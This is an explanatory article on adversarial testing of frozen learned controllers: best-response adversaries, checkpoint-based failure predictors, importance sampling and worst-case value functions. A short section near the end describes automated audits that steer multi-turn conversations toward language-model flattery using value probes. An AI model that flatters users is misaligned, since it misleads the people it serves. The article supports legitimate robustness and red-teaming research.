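# Training best-response adversaries against frozen policies to find where a learned controller fails

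## What is a best-response adversary, and why is it trained against frozen policies?

A best-response adversary is a program that searches for the conditions under which a particular controller performs worst. The controller is a learned policy, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions, such as joint targets for a walking robot, steering for a simulated car, or bids in a bluffing game. Testers first freeze the controller so that its parameters no longer change. They then train the adversary to pick starting states, disturbances or opposing moves, with a reward that rises as the controller's falls. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. The term "best response" comes from game theory, where it means the play that earns the most against a given opponent. Developers use such adversaries because a controller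 can pass thousands of ordinary trials and still fail in a situation that those trials almost never produce.

### A walking robot and its value function

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the learned controllers of four-legged robots. At each time step, the state s of such a robot and its surroundings includes the position and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body and the ground underfoot. The controller receives an observation of that state, which is often incomplete or noisy. In the simpler of the two cases they studied, the observation consists of 48 numbers, including the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity and the joint positions, but no measurements of the terrain. The controller outputs an action a, here a set of joint targets. Its policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. Physics, or a simulator, then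 produces the next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and the controller receives a reward r.

The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. The value function is the return that the controller will collect on average from a given state onward:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Suppose the robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. A stance from which it never falls has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while one from which it earns ten more points and then falls has a value of about 9.6. A complete map of V^π would therefore show every place where the controller fails, but nobody can tabulate it over dozens of continuous variables. Developers instead train a critic, a neural network that estimates the value function. The training relies on the Bellman equation, which states that the value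 of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state (see the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024).

The superscript π indicates which policy the value function belongs to. A state that is hopeless for one controller may be harmless for another. Developers usually save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training, and each checkpoint has its own value function.

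### Why random testing misses rare failures

The usual way to evaluate a controller is to run it from typical starting states and average the results. If it fails with probability ε per episode, the chance that n independent episodes show no failure at all is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nε). After 1/ε episodes that chance is still 37%, and it takes about 3/ε to bring it down to 5%. Hence the rule in Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*: to show with any confidence that a failure rate lies below ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes. (Their appendix puts the chance of seeing nothing after 2/ε episodes above 50%; their own formula gives 13.5%, which weakens the rhetoric but not the rule.)

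Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company must show a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile, which requires at least 100 million test miles. The same problem arose in simulation when they trained humanoids to stand. Each was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testing for as many episodes as training would still have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no fall. On average, random testing took 77 hours to find the first fall, though a search guided by the failures of earlier checkpoints found one far sooner.

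Random perturbations are even less likely to cause a failure that needs a sequence of events. If a robot falls only after ten successive pushes, each in the right one of four directions, random pushing produces that sequence about once in a million attempts. Adding more noise does not help much, because the noise does not depend on how the last push affected the robot. An adversary that observes the robot's state can learn the right push for each stage of the fall separately.

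*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) compares trained and untrained opponents in games between simulated humanoids. In a game where one robot must run past another, an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of the time. An opponent trained against the runner won 86% of the time.

An adversary can show that a controller fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, which random testing can estimate. Whether the failure matters depends on what the testers allowed the adversary to do.

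### What the adversary can change

A disturbance is whatever the adversary does at one time step. There are four channels through which it can reach the controller.

- The starting state: the adversary chooses where an episode begins and then does nothing more. Uesato and colleagues chose standing poses for the humanoid and track shapes for a simulated racing car, always from the distribution that ordinary episodes use.
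- Physical disturbances: pushes, extra payload, a foot that slips. Against the blind controller, Shi and colleagues let the adversary apply a horizontal force of up to 100 N on each axis to the robot's body, renewed at every control step, while the robot walked across flat ground at 0.4 m/s. A disturbance of this kind changes the physical state, so even a single one affects the whole of the episode after it.
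- Sensor readings: the physical state stays as it was, but the controller receives a false version of it. Such a disturbance does nothing unless it changes the controller's action. Shi and colleagues falsified only the robot's estimate of its own orientation, on the ground that modern joint encoders have negligible errors and orientation estimates do not. They also let the adversary issue awkward velocity commands, which enter the controller by the same route although a command cannot be false.
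- The moves of an opponent: the adversary controls another player in a shared world. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is often the only realistic channel. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car and so change its camera image, but cannot alter arbitrary pixels or make a building vanish.

The last two channels both act through the controller's input. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) describes one as adding a perturbation to the input directly and the other as producing a misleading input by moving a body into the controller's view.

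Every channel needs limits. Shi and colleagues point out that pushing a 50 kg robot with a force of 10,000 N would reveal nothing about its controller. They limit both the size of the disturbances and how fast they can change, using ranges based on experience in the field.

### Best responses and exploitability

Write J(π, α) for the controller's expected return when it follows π and the adversary follows α. In a zero-sum game the adversary's payoff is exactly −J, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The best response to π is the adversary that pushes the return lowest:

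br(π) = argmin over α of J(π, α)

The value of the game, v, is what the controller can guarantee itself under best play by both sides:

v = max over π of min over α of J(π, α) = min over α of max over π of J(π, α)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. Exploitability is the distance between the value of the game and what a given policy gets in its worst case:

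exploitability(π) = v − min over α of J(π, α)

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to a race between two quadruped robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Because the rewards are bounded and discounted, the two expressions for v are equal under standard assumptions.

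If the allowed pushes are so strong that no controller could stay upright, v is also low, so subtracting from v avoids counting a controller as exploitable just because it falls.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the definitions. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and v = 0. Suppose a controller instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

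| Opponent always plays | Controller's rock (1/2) | Controller's paper (1/4) | Controller's scissors (1/4) | Controller's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time. The controller then loses 0.25 a round on average, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Against an opponent who picks moves at random, the controller breaks even, as the equilibrium policy would, so its results would not reveal the bias toward rock no matter how many rounds they played. Always playing paper is a terrible strategy in general, since anyone who notices it can play scissors and win every round, but an adversary only has to be good against one policy.

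Published figures do not all use the same scale. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) uses NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players used the rock-heavy policy above, each could gain 0.25, so NashConv would be 0.5.

In robotics, an adversary trained with a zero-sum objective can also miss serious failures. A walking controller is rewarded largely for tracking the commanded speed, so an adversary that minimises this reward may only make the robot walk slightly too slowly. Shi and colleagues therefore penalise their adversary for every step on which the robot has not failed, where failure means a fall or a collision of the body.

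Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for most controllers. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that computing it means traversing the entire game tree, and they propose learning an approximate best response instead. A learned adversary can lower the controller's return no further than the true best response would, so the exploitability it measures is a lower bound. The adversary may have found only a local worst case. Wu and colleagues report a weaker measure, each robot's net loss to the strongest opponent it met in their evaluation.

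### What freezing the controller achieves

With both sides present, the next state depends on the controller's action a and on the disturbance d, with probability P(s′|s,a,d). Once π is fixed, the controller's action is just one more source of chance, and the adversary's designers can average it out:

P_π(s′|s,d) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a,d)

The reward folds in the same way: r_π(s,d) = −Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a,d). Neither expression includes a second decision-maker, so the two-player game has become a single-agent Markov decision process in which the controller is part of the environment. If the disturbance is a false sensor reading, it is added to the policy's input, and the transition sum becomes Σ_a π(a|s+d) P(s′|s,a). Gleave and colleagues add that the adversary's designers can use this result without knowing π, as long as they can run the controller and observe what it does. They must then train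 the adversary by trial and error, because the combined dynamics are unknown even when the physics is known.

Once the policy is frozen, standard reinforcement learning applies without modification. In a small problem, value iteration (repeated application of the Bellman equation, each time with the best available disturbance) converges to the exact best response. In large problems, the adversary still needs comparatively little training. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, against controllers that had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues trained best responses to frozen checkpoints of Solly, their program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, using a small network of three 64-unit layers. A network with layers four times as large did not exploit Solly any better.

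A fixed target also makes results comparable. In three-player Liar's Poker, one learner played against two frozen copies of the same checkpoint of the Solly agent. The learner won about 1 unit a round against a checkpoint with 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against much later checkpoints.

Training both sides at once offers neither advantage. Each update to the controller changes P_π, so the adversary learns from experience of a controller that no longer exists. In rock-paper-scissors, if the controller favours rock, the adversary shifts to paper, the controller then shifts to scissors, the adversary shifts to rock, and the cycle continues. In the experiments of *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), naive joint training circles the equilibrium in this way without reaching it. Self-play, which trains a policy against its own current version, assumes that a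 policy that beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) attributes the problem to this assumption, which fails in cyclic games. An adversary saved at the end of such a run is tuned to whatever the controller was doing at that point in the cycle.

As one remedy, Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, damps the rotation by pulling each update toward the running average of past policies, and proves that this converges from starting points near the equilibrium. This method is meant to produce a better controller, but to measure how exploitable the resulting networks are, Savcı freezes them and trains a fresh adversary against each.

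Freezing the policy also matches how safety-critical systems are deployed. Gleave and colleagues observe that developers of these systems normally validate a model and then fix its weights, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The frozen policy being tested is therefore the one in use. If a controller keeps learning after release, the test result applies only until the next update.

Many controllers have memory. The stronger of the two that Shi and colleagues attacked is a recurrent network, as are most of those in the robot games. The formula for P_π holds for these controllers only if the state s includes the contents of their memory. The adversary may also train against a policy pool, a fixed set of frozen policies, one of which is chosen at random for each episode. The adversary does not observe which policy was chosen, so the current physical state no longer contains all the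 information relevant to it. Bighashdel and colleagues show that the reduction still holds if the adversary remembers the whole episode so far. The pool then behaves like a single policy whose action probabilities are an average over its members, weighted by how likely each one is given the moves up to that point.

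## How can earlier checkpoints show where the final controller fails?

A controller that falls once in 110,000 episodes gives an adversary almost nothing to learn from. Its earlier checkpoints fell far more often, and developers usually have a record of those falls from training. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed training a network on that record to predict failures, then using its predictions to choose the starting states for testing the finished controller. Later work on testing learned controllers builds directly on this method, notably *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) and *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

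### The failure-probability predictor

Let x be a starting state, such as a standing pose for the humanoid or a track shape for the car, and let θ describe the policy. An episode from x ends in failure (C = 1) or it does not (C = 0). The same x can lead to either result, because both the controller and the simulator may act partly at random. The predictor is a neural network that estimates

f(x, θ) = P(C = 1 | x, θ)

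In these experiments, θ is much simpler than the controller's full set of weights. It records how far training had progressed when the episode took place and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training program was adding to the actions to make the controller explore.

Each training episode supplies one example (x, θ, C), so training the predictor requires no new simulation. Uesato and colleagues discarded the early episodes, in which the controllers failed constantly, and kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. They fitted f by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −[C log f + (1 − C) log(1 − f)], which is standard for yes-or-no classifiers.

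For driving, a small network with four layers of 32 units was enough. The humanoid's log held few failures even so, and there the predictor looks up the 32 past episodes most similar to the new one and weights each by its similarity:

f = (b + total weight of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + total weight of all neighbours)

The constant b is learned. If no past episode resembles the pose, all the weights are near zero and f is near 1/2. That is far higher than this controller's usual failure probability, so unfamiliar poses go near the top of the list for testing.

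The function f is also the value function of an adversary. Suppose the adversary only chooses x and receives a reward of 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its return is then C, and its expected return from x is f(x, θ). If the controller receives −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its value is V^π(x) = −f(x, θ), which is lowest in the states where f is highest.

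Because this adversary moves only once, the network can learn from the final outcome of each episode and needs no values for the states in between. An adversary that acts throughout the episode needs those values. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) points out that the predictor does not apply to such problems. The paper instead reuses what an adversary learned against one version of a system when testing the next version.

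### Choosing the starting states

The search for a failure has four steps.

1. Draw n starting states from the distribution that ordinary episodes use. Uesato and colleagues set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Compute f for each of them, which costs very little compared with running an episode.
3. Run the controller from the state with the highest f.
4. If it fails, stop. Otherwise draw n new states and repeat.

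Drawing a fresh batch of states for each attempt is safer than always testing the state that maximises f over the whole space, because f is only an estimate. If f were exactly right, running the controller repeatedly from that state would minimise the expected number of episodes before a failure. But the maximum may be hard to find, and the controller may be unlikely to fail there if the network's estimate is badly wrong. If the controller and simulator are both deterministic and the controller passes from that state once, it will pass every time, and the search will never end. Fresh batches avoid this problem and also keep the adversary within the ordinary distribution, so any failure it finds could have come up in an ordinary test.

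A larger n makes the selection depend more on f, because the winner comes from a larger batch. Raising n from a tenth of the default to the default and then to ten times the default cut the median number of episodes from 23 to 5 to 3 for driving, and from 173 to 33 to 11 for the humanoid. Over this range, errors in f therefore did not outweigh the benefit of selecting from a larger batch.

### Why the failures of a weak checkpoint are useful

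Suppose that the failure probability splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here g(x) measures how difficult the starting state is, and h(θ) measures how prone the policy is to failure. Suppose also that learning g to some accuracy takes 100 examples of failure, and that an early checkpoint fails once in 100 episodes. Collecting the examples from that checkpoint would take 10,000 episodes. The final humanoid fails once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting the same number from it would take 11 million, more than 35 times as many as its entire training took.

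The predictor still cannot learn h accurately for the final controller, because its training data includes so few of that controller's failures. This does not harm the search, since multiplying every f by the same constant does not change which of the n states ranks first. If a crouching pose is ten times as dangerous as an upright one for the early checkpoint, it is also ten times as dangerous for the final controller, whatever the value of h.

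Real policies do not factorise so neatly, but a neural network that receives both x and θ can learn some of the interactions between them. The method still depends on weak and strong checkpoints failing in related ways.

### How many episodes the search saved

Uesato and colleagues trained five controllers for each task and compared the search with two baselines, random testing and prioritised replay. Prioritised replay reruns the starting states that led to failures during training, most recent first. The table gives the median expected number of episodes to the first failure across the five controllers, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

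| Task | Search guided by f | Random testing | Replay of training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | found none |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

A failure is a collision with a wall in the driving task and a fall in the humanoid task. The humanoid's starting poses came from episodes in which another controller had kept it standing, so it should be possible to keep it standing from any of them.

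On the humanoid, replay alone took almost no work and cut the median amount of testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 11. The predictor cut it by a further factor of 300, so most of the gain comes from generalising to new poses rather than remembering old ones. Replay can also fail outright. One of the five humanoids had learned to cope with every pose on its list, so the search had to use random testing instead, which explains the figure of 220,000. In driving, the developers had trained the car on sharper turns than the test tracks contained. Fewer than 20 of the training failures were on tracks that could appear in testing, and the car completed all of those tracks.

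Random testing took 77 hours to find a failure on the humanoid. Using the predictor cut this to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the predictor's training. For driving, the median time fell from 2.7 hours to about 1 minute, plus 5 minutes of training.

Uesato and colleagues wanted the humanoid's failures to be as rare as possible. Because its reliability rose and fell during training, they tested the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate rather than simply using the last one.

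### Do weak and strong checkpoints fail in related ways?

If earlier checkpoints fail in different states from the final controller, the search wastes episodes on states that the controller has since learned to handle. It also gives a low f to states in which only the final controller fails, so it rarely tests them. Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is insufficient in that case. They support the assumption indirectly, by showing that the search worked on both tasks.

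In a more direct check, Xu and colleagues ran the final versions of three controllers from starting states recorded in their training logs. One controller parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one drives a simulated car called DonkeyCar.

| Task | States rerun | Failure rate in the log | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Failure rate of the final controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
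| Parking | 4,547 | 2.6% | 71 | 20 | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.0% | 439 | 406 | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 11.5% | 227 | 291 | 12.8% |

These figures imply that about 60% of the recorded failures had disappeared for parking and the humanoid, and nearly 40% for DonkeyCar. More than half of the states in which the final humanoid fell had been logged as passes. Individual failures thus carry over poorly to the final controller, which is consistent with the problems found with replay. However, some of the changes may have little to do with the controller's weaknesses. Biagiola and Tonella note that a failure during training can result from a random exploratory action, which the finished controller would not take.

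The general pattern of difficulty carries over from earlier checkpoints to the final controller better than individual failures do. Xu and colleagues measured how well several predictors ranked the starting states, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate. When tested against the final controllers, a plain classifier like Biagiola and Tonella's scored 0.061 on parking, 0.149 on the humanoid and 0.235 on DonkeyCar, or roughly two to four times the random score. These gains are much smaller than the 3,100-fold saving, partly because the measures differ. Every failure ranked too low reduces the area under the curve, whereas a first failure can be found quickly as long as the top-ranked states are dangerous. Failures were also far more common in these tasks, so there was less to gain over random testing.

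Xu and colleagues improved the predictions by using the step-by-step record of each episode, which the plain classifier does not use. Their predictor is a world model, a network that learns how an episode unfolds. It generates several imagined episodes from a given starting state. At each step it predicts the controller's next action, the probability that the episode ends there, and the probability that such an ending is a failure. Xu and colleagues multiply the two probabilities at each step, add up the products over each episode, and average the sums over the imagined episodes to get another estimate of f. This estimate scored 0.120, 0.198 and 0.422 on the three tasks.

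Later authors have also changed the search itself. Biagiola and Tonella do try to maximise f. Their tool, Indago, repeatedly alters a starting state to raise the predicted failure probability, often beginning from a state that caused a failure in training. They report that it finds 50% more failures than drawing a batch and ranking it. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago with a second objective, which rewards starting states that differ from one another.

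Xu and colleagues object to the Indago paper's method of counting failures. A search that starts from known failures may return them again, so Xu and colleagues count only failures that do not match one in the log. The table shows the average number of new failures each combination found in 50 test episodes when ten predictors of the same type voted together.

| Predictor and search | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
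|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, draw and rank | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Plain classifier, best active search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| World model, draw and rank | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| World model, best active search | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

Active search was clearly better for parking but worse for DonkeyCar, because there it used much of its budget replaying known failures. With the better predictor, the simple method from 2018 was still the best search on two of the three tasks, though the difference on the humanoid (21.5 versus 17.6) is not statistically significant.

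### Estimating how often the controller fails

The share of failures among states that the search chose for being dangerous would greatly exaggerate the failure rate ε in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starting states from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, and gives each result a weight equal to how much more often the state would have come up under the ordinary distribution p(x). After m episodes the estimate is

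ε̂ = (1/m) Σ_t [p(x_t) / q(x_t)] C_t

The estimate's expected value is the sum over x of q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x), where q cancels to leave the sum of p(x)f(x), which is ε. The estimate is therefore right on average for any q that doesn't rule out a state in which the controller can fail, although a poor choice of q makes it noisier.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the least noisy choice is

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x)

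The variance of ε̂ depends on the sum over x of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q is proportional to p√f, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose 1% of starting states are hazardous, and the controller fails in one of every 100 episodes that start in them but only one in a million that start elsewhere. The square-root rule raises the share of episodes that start in a hazardous state from 1% under random testing to about 50%, and counts each failure there as about 0.02 of a failure. The variance per episode falls by a factor of about 25, so the tester needs about 25 times fewer episodes for the same precision.

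The program draws states from p and keeps each state x with probability √f(x). It runs the controller from each state it keeps, divides the outcome by √f(x), averages the results, and multiplies by the average of √f over a large unfiltered sample from p. If every value of f is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels, so a poor estimate of h(θ) does no harm here either. Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than 1/2, since a larger one may work better when f is too high and a smaller one when f is too low.

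For driving, their method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. They determined the true rates by running 5 million ordinary episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

If the predictor misses a type of failure and sets f far too low in those states, the program almost never tests them, and a small sample will usually give too low a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues argue that this cannot have happened on a large scale in their tasks, because a badly neglected type of failure would have made the estimates vary wildly from one repetition to the next. Their argument is convincing because they could compare against millions of ordinary episodes. A tester who runs the procedure once has no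 such check, because a failure that never turns up in the sample adds nothing to its apparent variance. The risk is smaller when predictors are trained on weaker checkpoints, since these tend to set f too high rather than too low. A tester can reduce it further by also running ordinary random tests, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

The same estimates can help choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never failed, so random testing gave no reason to prefer one of these over another. Using the estimates based on f led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would pick.

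### Value functions that take the policy as an input

A number for training progress describes a policy only crudely, since it cannot distinguish two controllers at the same point in different training runs. In *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020), the value function takes the policy's weights as input. The paper defines three versions. V(θ) is the policy's expected return from its usual starting states, V(s, θ) is its expected return from a particular state s, and Q(s, a, θ) is its expected return from s if it first takes action a. If the only reward were a penalty for failure, V(s, θ) with its sign reversed would be the 2018 predictor f(x, θ), except that θ would hold the policy's weights instead of a number for training progress.

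Such a function might be used to evaluate policies that have never been run. Faccio and colleagues tested this on a simulated swimmer. They trained V(θ), froze it, and used it to improve five randomly initialised policies without using the simulator. When run, these policies had an average return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy in the training data. The policies were very small, though. With deeper networks, Faccio and colleagues obtained similar results only in the simplest environments, and they acknowledge that the approach works less well as the number of weights grows.

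Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, tackled the problem with more data. They trained V(θ) on a simulated four-legged "ant" in 4,096 parallel environments, each with a slightly different policy, and kept every policy weight between −0.1 and 0.1 to stop the weights growing without limit. Their method was competitive with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, but it needed at least 2,048 environments. Smaller set-ups struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return. Because V(θ) does not take a state as input, it can rank checkpoints but cannot be used to find a starting state where one of them will fall.

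Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, keep the state and action as inputs to the critic and add a description of the policy. To produce it, they run the policy on a small set of learned probe states and record its actions and internal activations. This works for large networks, and on eight simulated dog and humanoid tasks their algorithm matched or beat the strongest baseline. They caution that the experiments do not show how much of this result comes from giving the critic information about the policy, since the algorithm differs from the baselines in other ways. They also cite a 2023 benchmark in which earlier methods of this kind could not compete with a standard algorithm.

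These papers all use the value function to train better policies. Testing would require it to be accurate for the rare starting states where a good policy fails. A function that is accurate for typical returns may still be wrong about these states, because they contribute very little to its training error.

### Audits of language models

Failures are also scarce in automated audits of language models, where one model plays the user over many turns while another scores the replies for some unwanted behaviour, such as flattery. A well-behaved model rarely gets a high score, so there are few failures to learn from. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) treat the conversation so far as the state and train a value function to predict the scores still to come, discounted by 0.9 per turn. The function is a linear readout of the tested model's internal activations. The audit runs several versions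 of the conversation and continues those with the highest predicted value.

To get enough examples, the researchers used audits of a small, 4-billion-parameter model. They ran the recorded conversations through a larger model and paired its activations with the small model's scores. On 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the resulting value functions worked as well as ones trained on the larger models' own audits, to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a newer 31-billion-parameter model, the highest scores averaged 0.79, compared with 0.68 when the audit chose at random which versions to continue.

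The value function contributed the smaller part of the improvement over a standard audit. Keeping several versions of the conversation and choosing among them at random raised the average by 0.15 to 0.24, and the value function added another 0.06 to 0.10. All the tested models are from the Gemma family, so it remains open whether weak and strong models from different developers fail in similar enough ways for this to work.

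## How does an adversary learn to lower a controller's value step by step?

When an adversary chooses only the starting state, a failure predictor can learn from how episodes end, because each episode involves a single choice. An adversary that pushes a robot at every control step makes hundreds of choices per episode, and the push that knocks the robot over may work only because of another push two seconds earlier. To choose each push well, the adversary needs to estimate the return that the controller will still collect from the resulting state. For a frozen controller, that return depends on whether the attack stops or continues, and many early attacks relied on the return the controller would collect if the attack stopped.

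### Two Bellman equations for one controller

If nobody interferes, the value of a frozen controller π satisfies

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ V^π(s′) ]

If an adversary picks the worst allowed disturbance at every step, the controller's value is a different function, W^π:

W^π(s) = min over d in D(s) of Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,d) [ r(s,a,d) + γ W^π(s′) ]

Here D(s) is the set of disturbances that the testers allow in state s. If D(s) includes doing nothing, W^π is never higher than V^π. For false sensor readings, π(a|s) again becomes π(a|s+d), and d drops out of the other terms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived this form of the equation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They proved that it has a single solution, and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to that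 solution. Each application shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 applications reduce the error a hundredfold.

A controller with a high V^π can have a very low W^π. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which the best ordinary policy collects no reward under attack. A policy that acts at random does better, because false readings cannot change what it does.

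They also proved that the gap between the two values is at most a constant times the largest change in the controller's action probabilities that an allowed false reading can cause, measured on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward, or about 19,800 times that reward when γ = 0.99. At this γ, two values can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only for controllers whose action probabilities change by less than about 0.01 on this scale. For other controllers, testers have to estimate W^π by attacking them.

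In a small enough problem, researchers can compute the optimal adversary exactly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this for an agent on a grid. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, which ends the game, and loses 1 point each time it enters a trap. Without interference, it walks to the goal. When the adversary could misreport the agent's position by one cell, the agent entered a trap repeatedly and never reached the goal. The agent's policy was an exact table, so the adversary was not exploiting errors in a neural network.

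### Why lowering the ordinary value is not enough

At each step, the simplest attack chooses the disturbance that minimises the expected value of r + γV^π(s′). V^π(s′) is the return if the adversary does nothing from the next step on, so the calculation is correct only for the last disturbance of an attack.

Suppose an adversary can push a robot twice, and that the robot's return depends on the first push as follows.

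| First push | Return if the attack stops | Lowest return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Backward: the robot stumbles | 60 | 50 |
| Sideways: the robot ends up next to a ledge | 95 | 0 |

The one-step attack pushes the robot backward because 60 is less than 95, and the robot finishes with 50. The best response pushes it sideways and then off the ledge.

Testers can correct the mistake by computing the controller's value with the one-step adversary in place, choosing the disturbances that minimise this new value, and repeating both steps until nothing changes. Even the one-step adversary would push a robot off a ledge if the robot were standing next to it. The recomputed value of standing there is therefore 0, so in the second round the adversary pushes sideways. This procedure is called policy iteration, and the one-step attack is its first round. Further rounds never make the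 adversary weaker, and in small problems the procedure ends at W^π.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that do not plan ahead "myopic". They sort the existing rule-based attacks into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest adversary.

Some attacks on sensor readings also make the mistake of searching for the false reading ŝ with the lowest V^π(ŝ), which is the value of actually being in ŝ. The robot is still in s, and the false reading only affects which action it takes there. A robot whose sensors falsely show it tipping over may just bend its knees, which does no harm. The correct score to minimize is Q^π(s, π(ŝ)), where Q^π(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

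### The training loop

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can estimate the worst-case value directly. Its critic, Q(s,a,d), estimates the controller's return when the controller takes action a in state s, the adversary applies disturbance d, and the attack continues afterwards. The loop below trains one adversary against a pool of K frozen policies.

1. Initialise an adversary network α_φ(d|s) and a critic network Q_ψ(s,a,d), with parameters φ and ψ.
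2. Draw a frozen policy π_k from the pool, according to the pool's weights, and draw a starting state.
3. Roll out an episode. At each step, sample a disturbance d from the adversary and clip it to the allowed set D(s). Let π_k choose its action a, and store (s, a, d, r, s′, k).
4. Update the critic. For each stored step, sample the next action a′ from π_k and the next disturbance d′ from the adversary, and compute the target y = r + γQ_ψ(s′,a′,d′), or y = r if the episode ended. Change ψ to reduce (Q_ψ(s,a,d) − y)², holding y constant.
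5. Update the adversary. Change φ to reduce the average of Q_ψ(s,a,d), with a drawn from π_k and d from the adversary.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the average return of the frozen policies stops falling.
7. Freeze the adversary and measure that return on fresh rollouts.

If K is greater than 1, both networks take the episode so far as input instead of s alone, because the adversary does not observe k.

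The d′ in step 4 makes the critic account for future disturbances. If d′ were set to 0, the critic would learn the controller's value with no disturbances after the current step. Some designs leave the controller's action a out of the critic's input because a frozen controller is part of the environment. Their stored steps are then valid only while the controller does not change.

Step 7 calls for new episodes because testers usually train many adversaries and keep the strongest, and the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low. Zhang and colleagues (2021), for example, ran hundreds of adversaries against each controller, with 50 test episodes per attack. With 100 equally strong adversaries, the lowest average would lie about 2.5 standard errors below their true average. On a simulated four-legged "Ant", this bias could account for about 150 points of a drop of more than 6,500, so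 it hardly matters there, but it could easily produce a small drop on its own.

### Rewards and limits

The adversary's reward is usually −r, the controller's reward with its sign reversed. The behavior this encourages depends on how the task scores the controller. A walking robot that earns a point for every upright step scores lowest if it falls early, so the adversary has an incentive to end the episode. In the grid world, the agent loses a point each time it visits a trap, so the adversary has an incentive to prolong the episode.

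Testers who care only about falls can reward the adversary for falls alone. But every episode before the first fall earns the same reward, so the adversary has nothing to learn from until a fall happens.

The most common limit on false readings is a maximum error ε for each sensor at each step. Zhang and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.15 after rescaling the sensors to a common range. In their theory, the adversary receives a large penalty for any disturbance outside the limit, but their code instead allows the network to output a disturbance of any size and clips it to the limit before the controller receives it.

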